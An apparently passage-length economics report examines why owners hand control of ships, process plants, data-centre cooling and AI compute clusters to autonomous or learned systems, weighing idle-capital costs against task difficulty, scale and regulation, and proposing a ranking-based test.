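The best-known autonomous cargo ship, the battery-powered *Yara Birkeland*, carries containers of fertiliser along 11 nautical miles of Norwegian coast. According to Kooij and colleagues, it cost about five times as much as a conventional ship of its size, largely because of its batteries. The ship entered commercial service in 2022. About two years later, Yara, the fertiliser company that uses it, reported that it sailed two and a half times a week. Each trip takes about an hour, so the ship is idle nearly all the time. Removing its crew wouldn't change that, because the number of containers to move limits how often it sails.

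The ship completed its first fully autonomous voyage, under supervision, in March 2023. Yara still kept three people on board, which it attributed to "regulatory issues". Kongsberg, which monitors the ship from shore, said the crew was originally five and would soon fall to two.

The crews of ships that cross the Oslofjord for ASKO, a food wholesaler, are shrinking in the same gradual way. Ship Technology reports that one ship's crew fell from six people to three in a year and a half. By mid-2026, according to SINTEF, the electric ship *Marit* had two people on board while it awaited final approval, and three ships shared one chief engineer in a control centre on land. The next step is to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

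On *Marit* and *Yara Birkeland*, the engineer left the crew before the navigator, the reverse of the order Kooij and colleagues expected for a diesel ship. Both ships run on batteries, which need far less attention than a large diesel engine. This is some of the best evidence that engine maintenance keeps people on ordinary ships.

Japan has gone furthest with larger vessels. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the country's MEGURI2040 programme, reports that four ships had passed government inspection by the end of March 2026: a passenger ferry, two container ships and a vehicle carrier. One of them, the 135-metre *Genbu*, links Tokyo with Osaka and other ports. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls it the world's first container ship with navigation equivalent to Level 4. NYK (2026), a shipping company in the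 programme, says that ships at this level can operate without human intervention in specific areas or conditions.

The ships still carry crews. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the ferry's operator plans to use the autonomous functions fully once the crew knows the system better. As long as crew members stand by on the bridge, the ferry isn't under autonomous control in the sense used here. According to the Nippon Foundation, the programme aims for autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040, and ships with crews could meet that goal.

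AI may take over the steering of ocean ships to save fuel long before it replaces their crews. On the MUNIN bulk carrier, a route that cut fuel use by 1.3% would be worth as much as removing the crew alone. MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026) describes a plan to measure how much fuel Samsung's autonomous navigation system saves on a working ship of the Taiwanese shipping line Evergreen.

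Vessels with nobody on board are mostly small and do survey work. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that two of them, built for the Norwegian company Reach Subsea, were working in the North Sea and Australian waters in May 2026. SINTEF says that the first, which is 24 metres long, needs 75% fewer crew and produces 90% lower emissions than the large offshore ship it replaces. As with mine trucks, removing people made a smaller machine practical, since a survey vessel without cabins needs less space. Cargo ships have less room to shrink because they still have to hold the cargo.

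People on shore operate such vessels remotely at least part of the time, so not all of this counts as autonomous control. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, makes this point about the company in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*. The company's shore staff monitor several coastal surveillance vessels at once and intervene when necessary.

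### The international code

A ship that stays in one country's waters needs only that country's approval, but an ocean-going ship must meet international rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began to review its rules for autonomous ships in 2018 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026) and adopted a safety code in May 2026.

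The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable for a mandatory version. The IMO will develop it in 2028, after member states have gained experience with the voluntary code, and expects to adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The ship's master keeps overall responsibility but no longer has to be on board.

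The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, notes that the code also covers autonomous and remotely operated ships with crews. The number of ships approved under the code will therefore not show how many sail without people.

### Three readings of the slow pace

Owners may have too little to gain from automation, the work at sea may be too hard to automate, or international rules may be holding everyone back. The cost figures support the first explanation for ocean-going ships. The early backers include a fertiliser maker, a food wholesaler and a foundation, which also supports it, although some Japanese shipping companies have joined in.

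*Marit* still has two people on board while its owner waits for national approval, which depends on proof that the system is safe. The owner has already paid for the equipment and would save their wages by sending them ashore, so a small gain can't explain why they are still there. International rules can't explain it either, since the ship only crosses a Norwegian fjord. For ships that already have the technology, the difficulty of the work and the consequences of failure seem to matter more than cost.

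In 2015, MUNIN's researchers named four likely early candidates for autonomy, including a small battery-powered container shuttle and an offshore supply vessel, both in national waters. *Yara Birkeland* closely matches the first. Uncrewed survey vessels resemble the second, though they are smaller and do different work. But the researchers chose these cases because they had both simpler rules and more suitable machinery, so the prediction's success doesn't show whether the rules or the machinery mattered more.

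The table lists observations that could separate the three readings.

| Observation | Little to gain | Hard tasks | Slow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for ocean ships without living quarters once a binding code is agreed | Stay rare | Stay rare until engines need less attention | Rise quickly |
| Battery and diesel ships on the same domestic route, with equal wages | Whichever saves more loses its crew first | Battery ships lose their crews first | Both lose their crews when the rules change |
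| Ships with high-wage and low-wage crews under the same rules | High-wage crews go first | Little difference | Little difference |

Ships usually take two or three years to build, so owners who expect to use the binding code in 2032 would have to order them by about 2030.

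## Process plants and data centres: AI already in the control loop

Refineries and chemical plants already have crews working day and night, so removing the operators would add few productive hours. Yet they were among the first industrial sites to put a computer in control. On 4 April 1959, Texaco connected a computer to a unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, that turned light gases into heavier products. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *History of the HPI* (2022), the computer measured pressures, flows and temperatures, calculated how active the catalyst was, worked out which settings would give the most product for the least cost, and set the controls. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the computer acts directly on its measurements instead of printing advice for an operator. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* reports that the system made the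 unit more efficient and cut the cost of replacing catalyst.

### A two-year payback

The computer came from Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, an American electronics company, whose director of engineering published advice for other buyers that January. Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, gave them a rule of thumb for choosing a process:

Yearly value added × highest expected improvement ≥ half the cost of the system

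Value added is what the products are worth beyond the raw materials. A process that met this condition would pay for its computer within two years. Phister put the cost of a system at $200,000 to $300,000, including engineering and new instruments, which gives these minimum values:

| Expected improvement | Value added needed, $200,000 system | Value added needed, $300,000 system |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 million a year | $7.5 million a year |
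| 5% | $2 million a year | $3 million a year |
| 10% | $1 million a year | $1.5 million a year |

Texaco spent about $300,000 and hoped to make the unit 6% to 10% more efficient. To recover the cost in two years with a 10% gain, the unit had to add $1.5 million of value a year. It handled 1,600 barrels a day, so that was about $2.60 a barrel, or nearly $4.30 with a 6% gain. Crude oil then sold for around $3 a barrel, so either figure was a lot to expect of one unit. Texaco may have accepted a slower payback to try the technology.

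Phister's rule required a $300,000 computer to bring in $150,000 a year, even though it would cost $54,000 a year if it lasted ten years and had to earn an 8% return. Firms that followed the rule would have turned down many computers that could have made them money.

Money was therefore one reason some processes came under computer control before others, as the cost explanation predicts, but idle equipment had little to do with it. Phister told engineers to leave depreciation out of their equations, because a plant's fixed costs are the same however well it runs. The main justification for the computer was that the process would run better. It did not replace anyone. Phister wanted at least one operator always available to supervise it, and wanted operators to practise running the process without it regularly, since they might have to take over every couple of months.

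The gain formula used for the haul truck has no term for this, so it needs one more:

Value of better running = yearly value added × percentage improvement

This term is largest in plants where a lot of valuable material passes through one process, and those plants also tend to be expensive. A researcher who compared the prices of plants with the dates of their first computers might find that the most expensive plants got computers first and conclude that idle capital was the reason, even though the plants were hardly ever idle.

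Phister's other conditions concerned how difficult a process would be to control. Instruments had to measure the important variables accurately, the computer needed enough settings to adjust, and engineers had to know how the process would respond. Many plants didn't meet all of these conditions. Records were typically incomplete, and some important factors went unmeasured because nobody knew they mattered. Two years earlier, Phister and Grabbe (1957), in *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, had warned that complex design work might keep computers from spreading. At Port Arthur, engineers from both companies spent more than two and a half years on a feasibility study before the computer started work. A firm using Phister's method would first look for processes worth improving, then drop those it couldn't measure or describe.

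Systems like Texaco's usually adjusted the targets of ordinary controllers, but in 1962 Monsanto in Louisiana and ICI in Britain replaced many of those controllers with a computer. *Promoting the prosaic* (2010) describes how computers brought automation to chemicals, steel and power generation during the 1960s.

Later refinery projects also had reasons unrelated to idle hours. When Texaco began to modernise its Los Angeles refinery in 1982, it started with the most poorly controlled unit, and *Delayed coking unit* notes that the choice was not based on age. Oil & Gas Journal's *Advanced Controls Pay Out in 6 Weeks at Texas Refinery* describes a Marathon refinery that used new controls to make more of its valuable products and less of the cheap ones. Marathon earned the money back in six weeks, and its equipment worked no harder because the company chose not to put more oil through the plant.

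### How a learned controller works

A conventional controller keeps one measurement, such as the liquid level in a tank, close to a target called the set-point. The usual method, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, moves a valve according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) uses a model of the process to coordinate several controllers. Engineers design both in advance, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from training.

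*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the software that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The software rules out actions that would break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence. From the rest, it picks the action that should use the least energy.

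The AI runs in the cloud and sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a second set of limits before adjusting any equipment. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn the AI off at any time, and fixed rules then run the cooling.

The system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Operators supervise the cooling as a whole, much as controllers in Perth supervise Rio Tinto's trucks, but they don't approve each change. The system is therefore autonomous, though within narrow limits. Google gave up some energy savings to keep those limits tight.

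### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The longest-running case of AI control in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which ENEOS Materials uses to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column is heated by steam and by waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Operators have to keep the liquid at a steady level while using as much of the free waste heat as possible. Conventional control couldn't do this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

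Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained an AI controller to move the valves. Trial and error on the real column could have spoiled the product, so the company's engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. For the next six months, the controller only recommended settings, and operators reviewed each one and typed in those they accepted. After that, the AI moved the valves itself within fixed limits, while the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdown systems stayed on.

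In January and February 2022, a reinforcement learning controller ran a column at an ENEOS chemical plant for 35 days without anyone taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS formally adopted the system after nearly a year of tests, in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The controller has now been in routine use for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

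Yokogawa says the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to keep the liquid level steady, so the saving for the whole column may be much smaller. These results come from the supplier and its customer, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

Saving wages can't have been the main reason for the project. Adjusting valves every 15 minutes means about 35,000 adjustments a year. If each would have taken an operator two minutes, the AI saved under 1,200 hours of work a year, well short of one full-time job, and the operators still had the rest of the plant to run. The column already ran continuously, so there were few idle hours to recover. As at Port Arthur, most of the gain came from running the process better.

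ENEOS chose the column by looking for a job that older automation had failed to do. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a conference of Yokogawa's users that the company didn't want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, Control Global reports. ENEOS also wanted useful data and a clear goal, much as Phister had recommended. In plants like this, engineers automated the easy jobs decades ago, so learned control starts with jobs that were too hard for fixed rules but that a simulator can represent well.

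The timing of the project depended partly on chance and public money. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the company proposed the test to demonstrate its technology, Japan's industry ministry subsidised it, and managers from the two companies already knew each other from a committee on AI reliability. The project is good evidence that AI could do the job by 2022, but weak evidence that the job was the most profitable one available.

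The operators' accounts also show that they came to supervise the AI less. During the 35-day run, some phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later became comfortable leaving it alone. Plant staff now describe the controller as completely reliable, and say they can always go back to conventional control.

### From one column to a standard product

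Saudi Aramco has since tried the same method on a larger process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several learned controllers working together at the Fadhili gas plant, where a liquid called amine removes acidic gases from natural gas. These "agents" are trained only for this job and are not language models. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, again starting on a simulator. Early results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures in October 2025.

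In November 2026 Yokogawa released a version of CENTUM, the control system it sells to plants, that includes AI features as standard and supports AI control (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). This release could matter more for adoption than another successful trial, because it could reduce the saving needed to justify AI control. Texaco's $300,000 computer would cost nearly $2.9 million in 2022 money, so only a large saving could justify it. A plant that already has the hardware and much of the software would pay mainly for the engineering for each process, which a much smaller saving can cover.

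### Cooling data centres

Data centres need cooling all the time, so AI control recovers no idle hours there either. Google began in 2016 with a system that only gave recommendations. Operators found that following them took too much effort and asked whether the AI could make the changes itself. Letting it do so did save some labour, although Google says the main purpose is to save energy.

When Google switched to direct control, the energy needed per unit of cooling fell by 12%, and nine months later it was about 30% lower than before the switch. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. But they compared the system with its own past performance, so changes in equipment or weather may account for part of it.

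Other estimates are more modest. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics questioned Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. It also cites a 2025 test in a working data centre, in which a learned controller cut energy use by 14% to 21%. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes early learned controllers that reduced cooling costs by a little over 10% compared with manual settings. It adds that many studies report how accurately a model predicts energy use or workloads, but not whether using the model saved energy.

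Data centre suppliers have been keener on AI than their customers. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of suppliers said their products had AI features, most often for cooling and energy management. But Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* found that only 31% of operators would let a well-trained AI adjust settings such as cooling temperatures, even within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, only 16% would let it change how mechanical and electrical equipment is configured. These figures measure what operators would allow, so the share that has handed over control may be even lower.

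The high cost of idle computers may make data centre owners more cautious about letting AI control the cooling. Suppose a large AI data centre uses 20 megawatts for cooling and pays $80 per megawatt-hour. Its cooling bill is about $14 million a year, so a 15% saving from AI control would be worth $2.1 million. If the computers cost $170,000 an hour to own, a realistic figure for 100,000 AI chips, about 12 extra hours of downtime a year would cancel that saving.

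### What an idle computing cluster costs

AI developers train their models on clusters of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Uptime Institute found that data centres replace their servers after about 41 months. Over that lifetime, with an 8% return, the capital charge is about $14,900 a year, or $1.70 an hour. If the accelerator lasts six years, the charge falls to about $1.13 an hour. As a rough check, a common accelerator, Nvidia's H100, typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, a price that also covered electricity, staff and the supplier's profit.

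One idle accelerator therefore wastes less money than an idle highway truck. But a single training run can use thousands of accelerators at once, and if one fails, the rest usually have to stop. So the table counts the whole cluster as one machine and compares it with machines from earlier sections.

| Machine | Capital charge per hour |
|---|---|
| Average American highway truck | $2.80 |
| Hypothetical haul truck | $103 |
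| MUNIN's bulk carrier | $360 |
| Hypothetical airliner | $2,050 |
| 16,384 accelerators | $28,000 |
| 100,000 accelerators | $170,000 |

AI developers also have very few employees for the equipment they use. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research and development. OpenAI then had roughly 2,000 employees, so it spent about $3.5 million on computing per employee. The hypothetical haul truck has a capital charge of $225,000 per operator on its roster. OpenAI's figure includes electricity and suppliers' profits because it rents most of its computers, but the difference is still very large.

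In computing, "utilisation" can mean either the share of time that accelerators spend on useful jobs or how much arithmetic they do compared with their theoretical maximum. Meta reported in 2024 that the cluster training its Llama 3 model was doing useful work more than 90% of the time, but achieved only about 40% of its maximum arithmetic. Much of that shortfall comes from chips waiting for data or for each other, which removing people would not fix. Shared research clusters can be much less busy. An older Microsoft study found that accelerators assigned to jobs were computing only about half the time.

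Many owners of ordinary data centres don't know how busy their servers are. Excluding companies that rent space to other firms and can't see this data, only about 42% of the operators in Uptime Institute's survey track server utilisation. If the cost of idle computers guided their decisions about automation, we would expect most of them to track utilisation. AI developers have much more expensive hardware and probably watch it more closely.

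### Restarting after a fault

Large clusters are interrupted too often for their owners to leave repairs to people. Over 54 days, a Meta cluster of 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, usually by restarting the job from its last saved copy, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

If an engineer had needed half an hour to restart the job each time, the cluster would have stood idle for about 210 hours, costing $5.8 million at $28,000 an hour. Keeping two engineers on duty around the clock would take about nine people. At $500,000 each per year, they would cost about $670,000 over the same 54 days. The idle cluster would therefore have cost nearly nine times as much as the labour. In mines and trucking, wages were usually higher than the cost of idle machinery.

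The waste also grows quickly with size. If n accelerators each fail f times an hour, every failure stops the cluster for r hours, and each accelerator costs c dollars an hour to own, then the hourly waste is:

n × f × r × n × c = f × r × c × n²

A cluster twice as large fails twice as often, and each failure stops twice as much equipment, so it wastes four times as much machine time. This scaling holds only while stoppages take up a small part of the time. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would break down about every half hour, and if each repair took half an hour, it would be stopped for about as long as it ran.

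This case is the strongest support for the idle-capital theory among the industries considered so far. The machine is extremely expensive, it would stand idle for many hours waiting for people, and its owners have handed the job to software. But the job is restarting from a saved copy, which fixed rules can do well. The case therefore shows that owners readily give up control when idle time is expensive and the task is easy, but it doesn't show what they would do if the task were hard.

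Computer owners have long done the same. In the early 1950s, large computers often stood idle while staff set up the next job. In 1956, General Motors and North American Aviation wrote one of the first operating systems, for the IBM 704, so that the computer could start the next job by itself. This automated the simplest part of running an expensive computer three years before Texaco's refinery closed the loop.

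### Scheduling and experiments

Newer AI systems improve the software that decides which computer runs which job. In 2025 Google described AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a capital charge of $1.5 billion a year, recovering the same share would be worth about $10 million a year.

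AlphaEvolve wrote a short scheduling rule that engineers could read and test before they installed it, but it doesn't run the scheduler. Google preferred this rule to a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the rule was easier to understand and debug. Google put idle computing capacity to use without giving a learned system control of its computers, so a high cost of idleness doesn't always lead to AI control.

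Agents act more independently when they run experiments. As described earlier, OpenAI's agents already complete most checks on training runs and some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. An agent writes the code, starts the job, reads the results and decides what to change for the next attempt.

Checking training runs fits the cost explanation well. A run can go wrong without stopping, and the accelerators then keep working on a useless result. If a run on 1,000 accelerators goes wrong at midnight and a researcher notices at eight in the morning, the delay wastes about $13,600 of capital. An agent that reads the logs every few minutes could prevent most of that loss for far less. The usual measure of utilisation doesn't capture this waste, because the accelerators are busy all night.

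Idle hardware is a weaker reason to let agents design and run experiments. When a researcher goes home, the scheduler can give the accelerators to somebody else's job, so a cluster with a long queue stays busy. An agent that works all night finishes its own experiment sooner but may not increase the cluster's total use. The main benefit is that each researcher can try more ideas.

Agents also use accelerators. The highest bills reported for AI researchers' coding agents are $23,000 a day, which would cover the capital charge on about 560 accelerators for 24 hours. A developer is unlikely to spend that much just to fill gaps in its schedule.

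The timing also suggests that task difficulty is the better explanation. Agents began doing long research tasks at AI developers at about the same time as they took on long programming tasks in ordinary firms, where a programmer's equipment costs a few thousand dollars. If idle computing were the main cause, agents should have taken over work on the clusters well before they spread to those firms. AI developers do use their own models before releasing them, but this early access alone could explain any short lead they had.

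Comparing research groups within a single company would provide better evidence. If groups with many accelerators handed their experiments to agents before groups that did similar work with fewer, the cost of idle computing probably mattered. AI developers have the records to check this, but none appears to have published the comparison.

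## What statistical studies of adoption show

The cases so far cover about twenty kinds of machine, too few to separate the effects of price, difficulty and rules confidently. Larger samples exist, but no economist appears to have ranked machines by the cost of their idle hours and compared that ranking with the order in which AI replaced their operators. The closest studies estimate which tasks would be worth automating. They find that cost matters a great deal, but this is mostly the cost of building the AI, not of leaving machinery idle.

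### When a vision system pays for itself

In the 2024 working paper *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images. They searched O*NET for tasks that this software could in principle do, such as checking parts for defects, and found 414 in American businesses outside farming.

For each task they asked people who knew the work how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job. They then estimated what it would cost to build a system that accurate. In their model, a firm automates if:

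Cost of building the system + five years of upkeep, retraining and computing < five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task

One study gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spots spoiled food would save about $14,400 a year in wages, or $65,000 over five years at the study's 5% discount rate. Engineering alone would cost $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year afterwards, about $2.9 million in total. The bakery would need about 220 bakers for the wage savings to cover that.

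Only 23% of the wages paid for vision work are for tasks that firms would find worthwhile to automate. The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of vision wages worth automating |
|---|---|
| Base case, each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the work it replaces | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team builds the system | 49% |
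| One system serves the whole American economy | 88% |

The second row is the closest the study comes to addressing idle machinery. Svanberg and colleagues note that a factory could add a third shift more easily with a vision system than by hiring, but they leave this benefit out of the base case. Even if it doubled the value of every system, the share would rise by only seven percentage points, compared with 65 from sharing one system across the economy. Because the doubling applies equally to every task, the result can't show whether tasks beside expensive idle machines would be automated first.

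The study doesn't compare cost with difficulty, because it counts a task that demands near-perfect accuracy as expensive. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy. The researchers had no data above that level, so they had to extend their cost curve to cover it.

The new measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations from 2010 to 2020, while the best earlier measure explained 10.7%. The new measures combined exposure with cost, so this tiny improvement is no evidence that cost helped. Unemployment is also a poor substitute for adoption.

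The costs are also out of date. General AI models can now interpret many images without extra training, so the 49% row is probably closer to what a firm faces today.

### Automating part of a task

Several of the same researchers later allowed firms to automate only part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat a visual task as a series of choices between categories. They assume that the time a person needs depends on how much uncertainty is left to resolve:

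Share of labour replaced = uncertainty the AI removes / uncertainty the worker would have to remove

Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally likely types. Identifying a part takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits of information. If the job allows 0.2 bits of uncertainty to remain, 2.8 bits must be removed. An AI that leaves 0.9 bits removes 2.1, so it replaces 2.1/2.8, or 75%, of the labour. Replacing the last 25% may cost far more than the first 75%, because each further gain in accuracy takes much more data and computing. A firm may therefore do best to automate only the first 75% and keep a person for the hard cases.

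When each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for work that accounts for only 10.8% of the wages paid for vision tasks, including 2.4 percentage points from tasks that AI takes over completely. The total share rises to 96.7% if one system serves a whole industry group and to 99.6% if one serves the whole economy. In the economy-wide case, AI takes over nearly all of this work completely.

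Li and colleagues used new training experiments and counted only the part of each task that the AI would do, so the fall from 23% to about 11% for single firms doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between the two studies.

Partial automation in this sense can still involve autonomous control. Where one system serves an industry group and automates only part of a task, it does 93% of the work on average. If nobody approves the decisions it makes in that work, the system controls them, even though a person handles the other 7%.

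Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any supplier could quickly win enough customers to reach the highest figures, since firms resist change and may not want to share their data. Driverless trucks are a more favourable case, because Komatsu, Pronto and Aurora already sell one system to many owners.

### Scale is not capital intensity

A firm still faces fixed costs when it builds on someone else's model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its customer service staff with a chatbot. The bank has to adapt a model to its own data before the chatbot can answer anyone, and it may never recover that cost if it has few customers.

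Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model of automation around this kind of cost in *AI and Scale*. In the model, AI has an advantage over workers in a task if it does each extra unit of work more cheaply, and also if there is enough work to cover the fixed cost. Scale accounts for about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage across tasks, according to the abstract that the Federal Reserve posted in May 2026. In a draft dated March 2026, the figure was roughly three quarters.

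Both figures come from a calibrated model, not from observing firms adopt AI for different tasks. Lashkari and colleagues chose some of the model's values so that it reproduced how many American firms used computer vision in 2023, and they took the cost of training from their own experiments. They then used the model to calculate how much scale mattered. If they overestimated the fixed costs, they also overestimated the importance of scale.

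The model's other results have changed a lot between versions. The projected increase in output from computer vision by 2075 fell from about 18% in an earlier abstract on OxTalks, a University of Oxford events site, to about 7% in the March 2026 draft.

Scale and capital intensity are easy to confuse because both involve large sums of money. Scale is the amount of work over which a firm or supplier can spread the cost of a system, whereas capital intensity is the value of equipment per worker. Suppose a supplier spends F on developing a system for N machines, and each machine then saves its owner s. The project can pay only if:

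N × s > F

If the fixed cost is $30 million, each of 1,000 machines has to save $30,000 to cover it, but each of ten machines would have to save $3 million. The price of the machines affects this only through the saving per machine, since a more expensive machine may save more when it runs for longer. Amazon has a huge number of warehouse robots with little capital in each, whereas large container ships are few and expensive.

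The finding about scale therefore supports an explanation based on cost, but not the one based on idle machinery. It fits AT&T's decision to automate its biggest cities first and helps explain why suppliers developed autonomous trucks before autonomous shovels.

### Capital across 68 countries

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, found that countries with more capital per worker generally leaned less towards technology that replaces people. We might expect the reverse if expensive equipment encourages owners to remove operators. The study classified 18,797 tasks in 124 countries by whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of the work and whether it would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or be able to do either. It then compared the results with national statistics for the 68 countries that had complete data.

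Countries with more capital per worker had a larger share of tasks that technology could affect only by assisting workers, and a smaller share that it could affect only by replacing them. Both are shares of all the tasks technology could affect. Capital per worker was the best single predictor of the first share.

These are predictions by a language model, not records of what firms did. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a short description of each task and the name of a country, and asked it to judge ordinary workplaces there in 2026. They told it to count a task as exposed only if the technology was good enough and cheap enough for typical employers to use less labour. The label therefore combines difficulty and cost, which a test of the cost explanation has to separate.

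The results may also be partly circular. If the text given to a model mentions Belgium, the model may classify the task differently because its training data links Belgium with modern factories and careful regulation. A correlation with Belgium's capital stock would then partly reflect the model's existing associations with rich countries.

In 11 of 12 countries, the labels improved predictions of how advanced firms' technology was, and in 19 of 23 they improved predictions of how many firms used AI. But for individual tasks, the labels were only very weakly linked to actual use of Claude, and a second language model agreed only 75% of the time on whether a task was exposed. None of these checks shows whether technology replaced or assisted workers in practice.

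In rich countries, the three industries where technology could replace workers in the largest share of tasks are paper, oil refining and chemicals. All three use a lot of capital, so capital goes with replacement here, although it goes with assistance when we compare countries. The industry pattern doesn't support the theory of idle capital either, because Shapiro's data show plants like these running almost continuously.

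The national figures can't separate the effect of capital from that of other advantages, because rich countries also have more schooling, better internet access and more effective governments. Garg and colleagues' national statistics explained about 92% of the differences in the replacement share between countries, but only about 19% of the differences between countries in the same income group.

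### Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys record actual use, but they ask mostly about AI in general. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. Something besides technical potential affects adoption, but it could be rules or habit as easily as cost.

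The New York Fed asked businesses in its region in August 2026 why they had not adopted AI. Cost was the least common reason, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. More than a third of non-adopters worried about privacy and security, a similar share doubted AI's accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. These answers fit the rival explanations better than the cost explanation. But an office that can buy a chatbot for a few dollars a month has little reason to complain about the price. Similarly, the price of using Claude had little effect on what business customers used it for. A quarry that has to pay for a radio network might be more likely to cite cost.

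Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If that is also true of heavy machinery, a forecast based on wages and idle hours would leave out much of why firms adopt AI.

None of these three surveys appears to measure unsupervised control or report adoption by capital per worker. The closest evidence on capital comes from French firms. According to MIT FutureTech, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli found that firms that develop their own AI tend to be larger and newer, and to own more information technology. But information technology is only one kind of capital, and a firm that develops AI may not let it run anything unsupervised.

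Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, comes closer to measuring control. It surveys firms on whether they use AI that lets machines move by making their own decisions, as self-driving vehicles and drones do. A firm can answer yes even if a person stands beside the machine, so the survey still doesn't measure autonomous control.

Statistical offices could match survey answers about AI use to company accounts to get capital per worker, but these company-wide figures would reveal little about which machines AI controls. If Rio Tinto's accountants used a chatbot, a survey would record a very capital-intensive company adopting AI, even if every truck still had a human driver.

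### Designing a fair test

A better study would treat each type of machine at each site as one case. Researchers would list the cases from equipment registers before finding out which machines run unsupervised, and then record the following for each case.

| What to record | How to measure it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | Price, working life and required return in the year before the owner decided | Using today's fleet, which autonomy may already have changed |
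| Utilisation gap | Hours when work was waiting but no operator was there, from dispatch records | Counting all idle time |
| Labour saving | Operators' full cost minus that of new remote staff and technicians | Leaving out flights and housing |
| Task difficulty | How often the same system needs help on each task, or ratings from engineers who don't know what owners have automated | Calling a task easy because a machine does it |
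| Site access | Who can enter, and who sets the traffic rules | Ignoring that closed sites also make the task easier |
| Autonomous control | Date of the first unsupervised commercial run, and the share of hours since | Counting remote control or supervised runs |

The studies of scale suggest adding two variables to the test: the cost of the system and the number of similar machines a supplier could equip with it. Without these, the test could reject the idle-cost explanation just because few mines need shovels.

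The researchers could then rank the machines by each predictor and compare the rankings with the order in which owners automated. One simple score, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of machines:

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A predictor's score is the number of pairs it ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four machines make six pairs, so a predictor that gets five right and one wrong scores 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1. The cost explanation would be supported if the full yearly gain scored higher than difficulty among machines with similar site access. Support for the idle-capital theory would also require that capital charge multiplied by utilisation gap improve the ranking after the researchers had allowed for labour savings.

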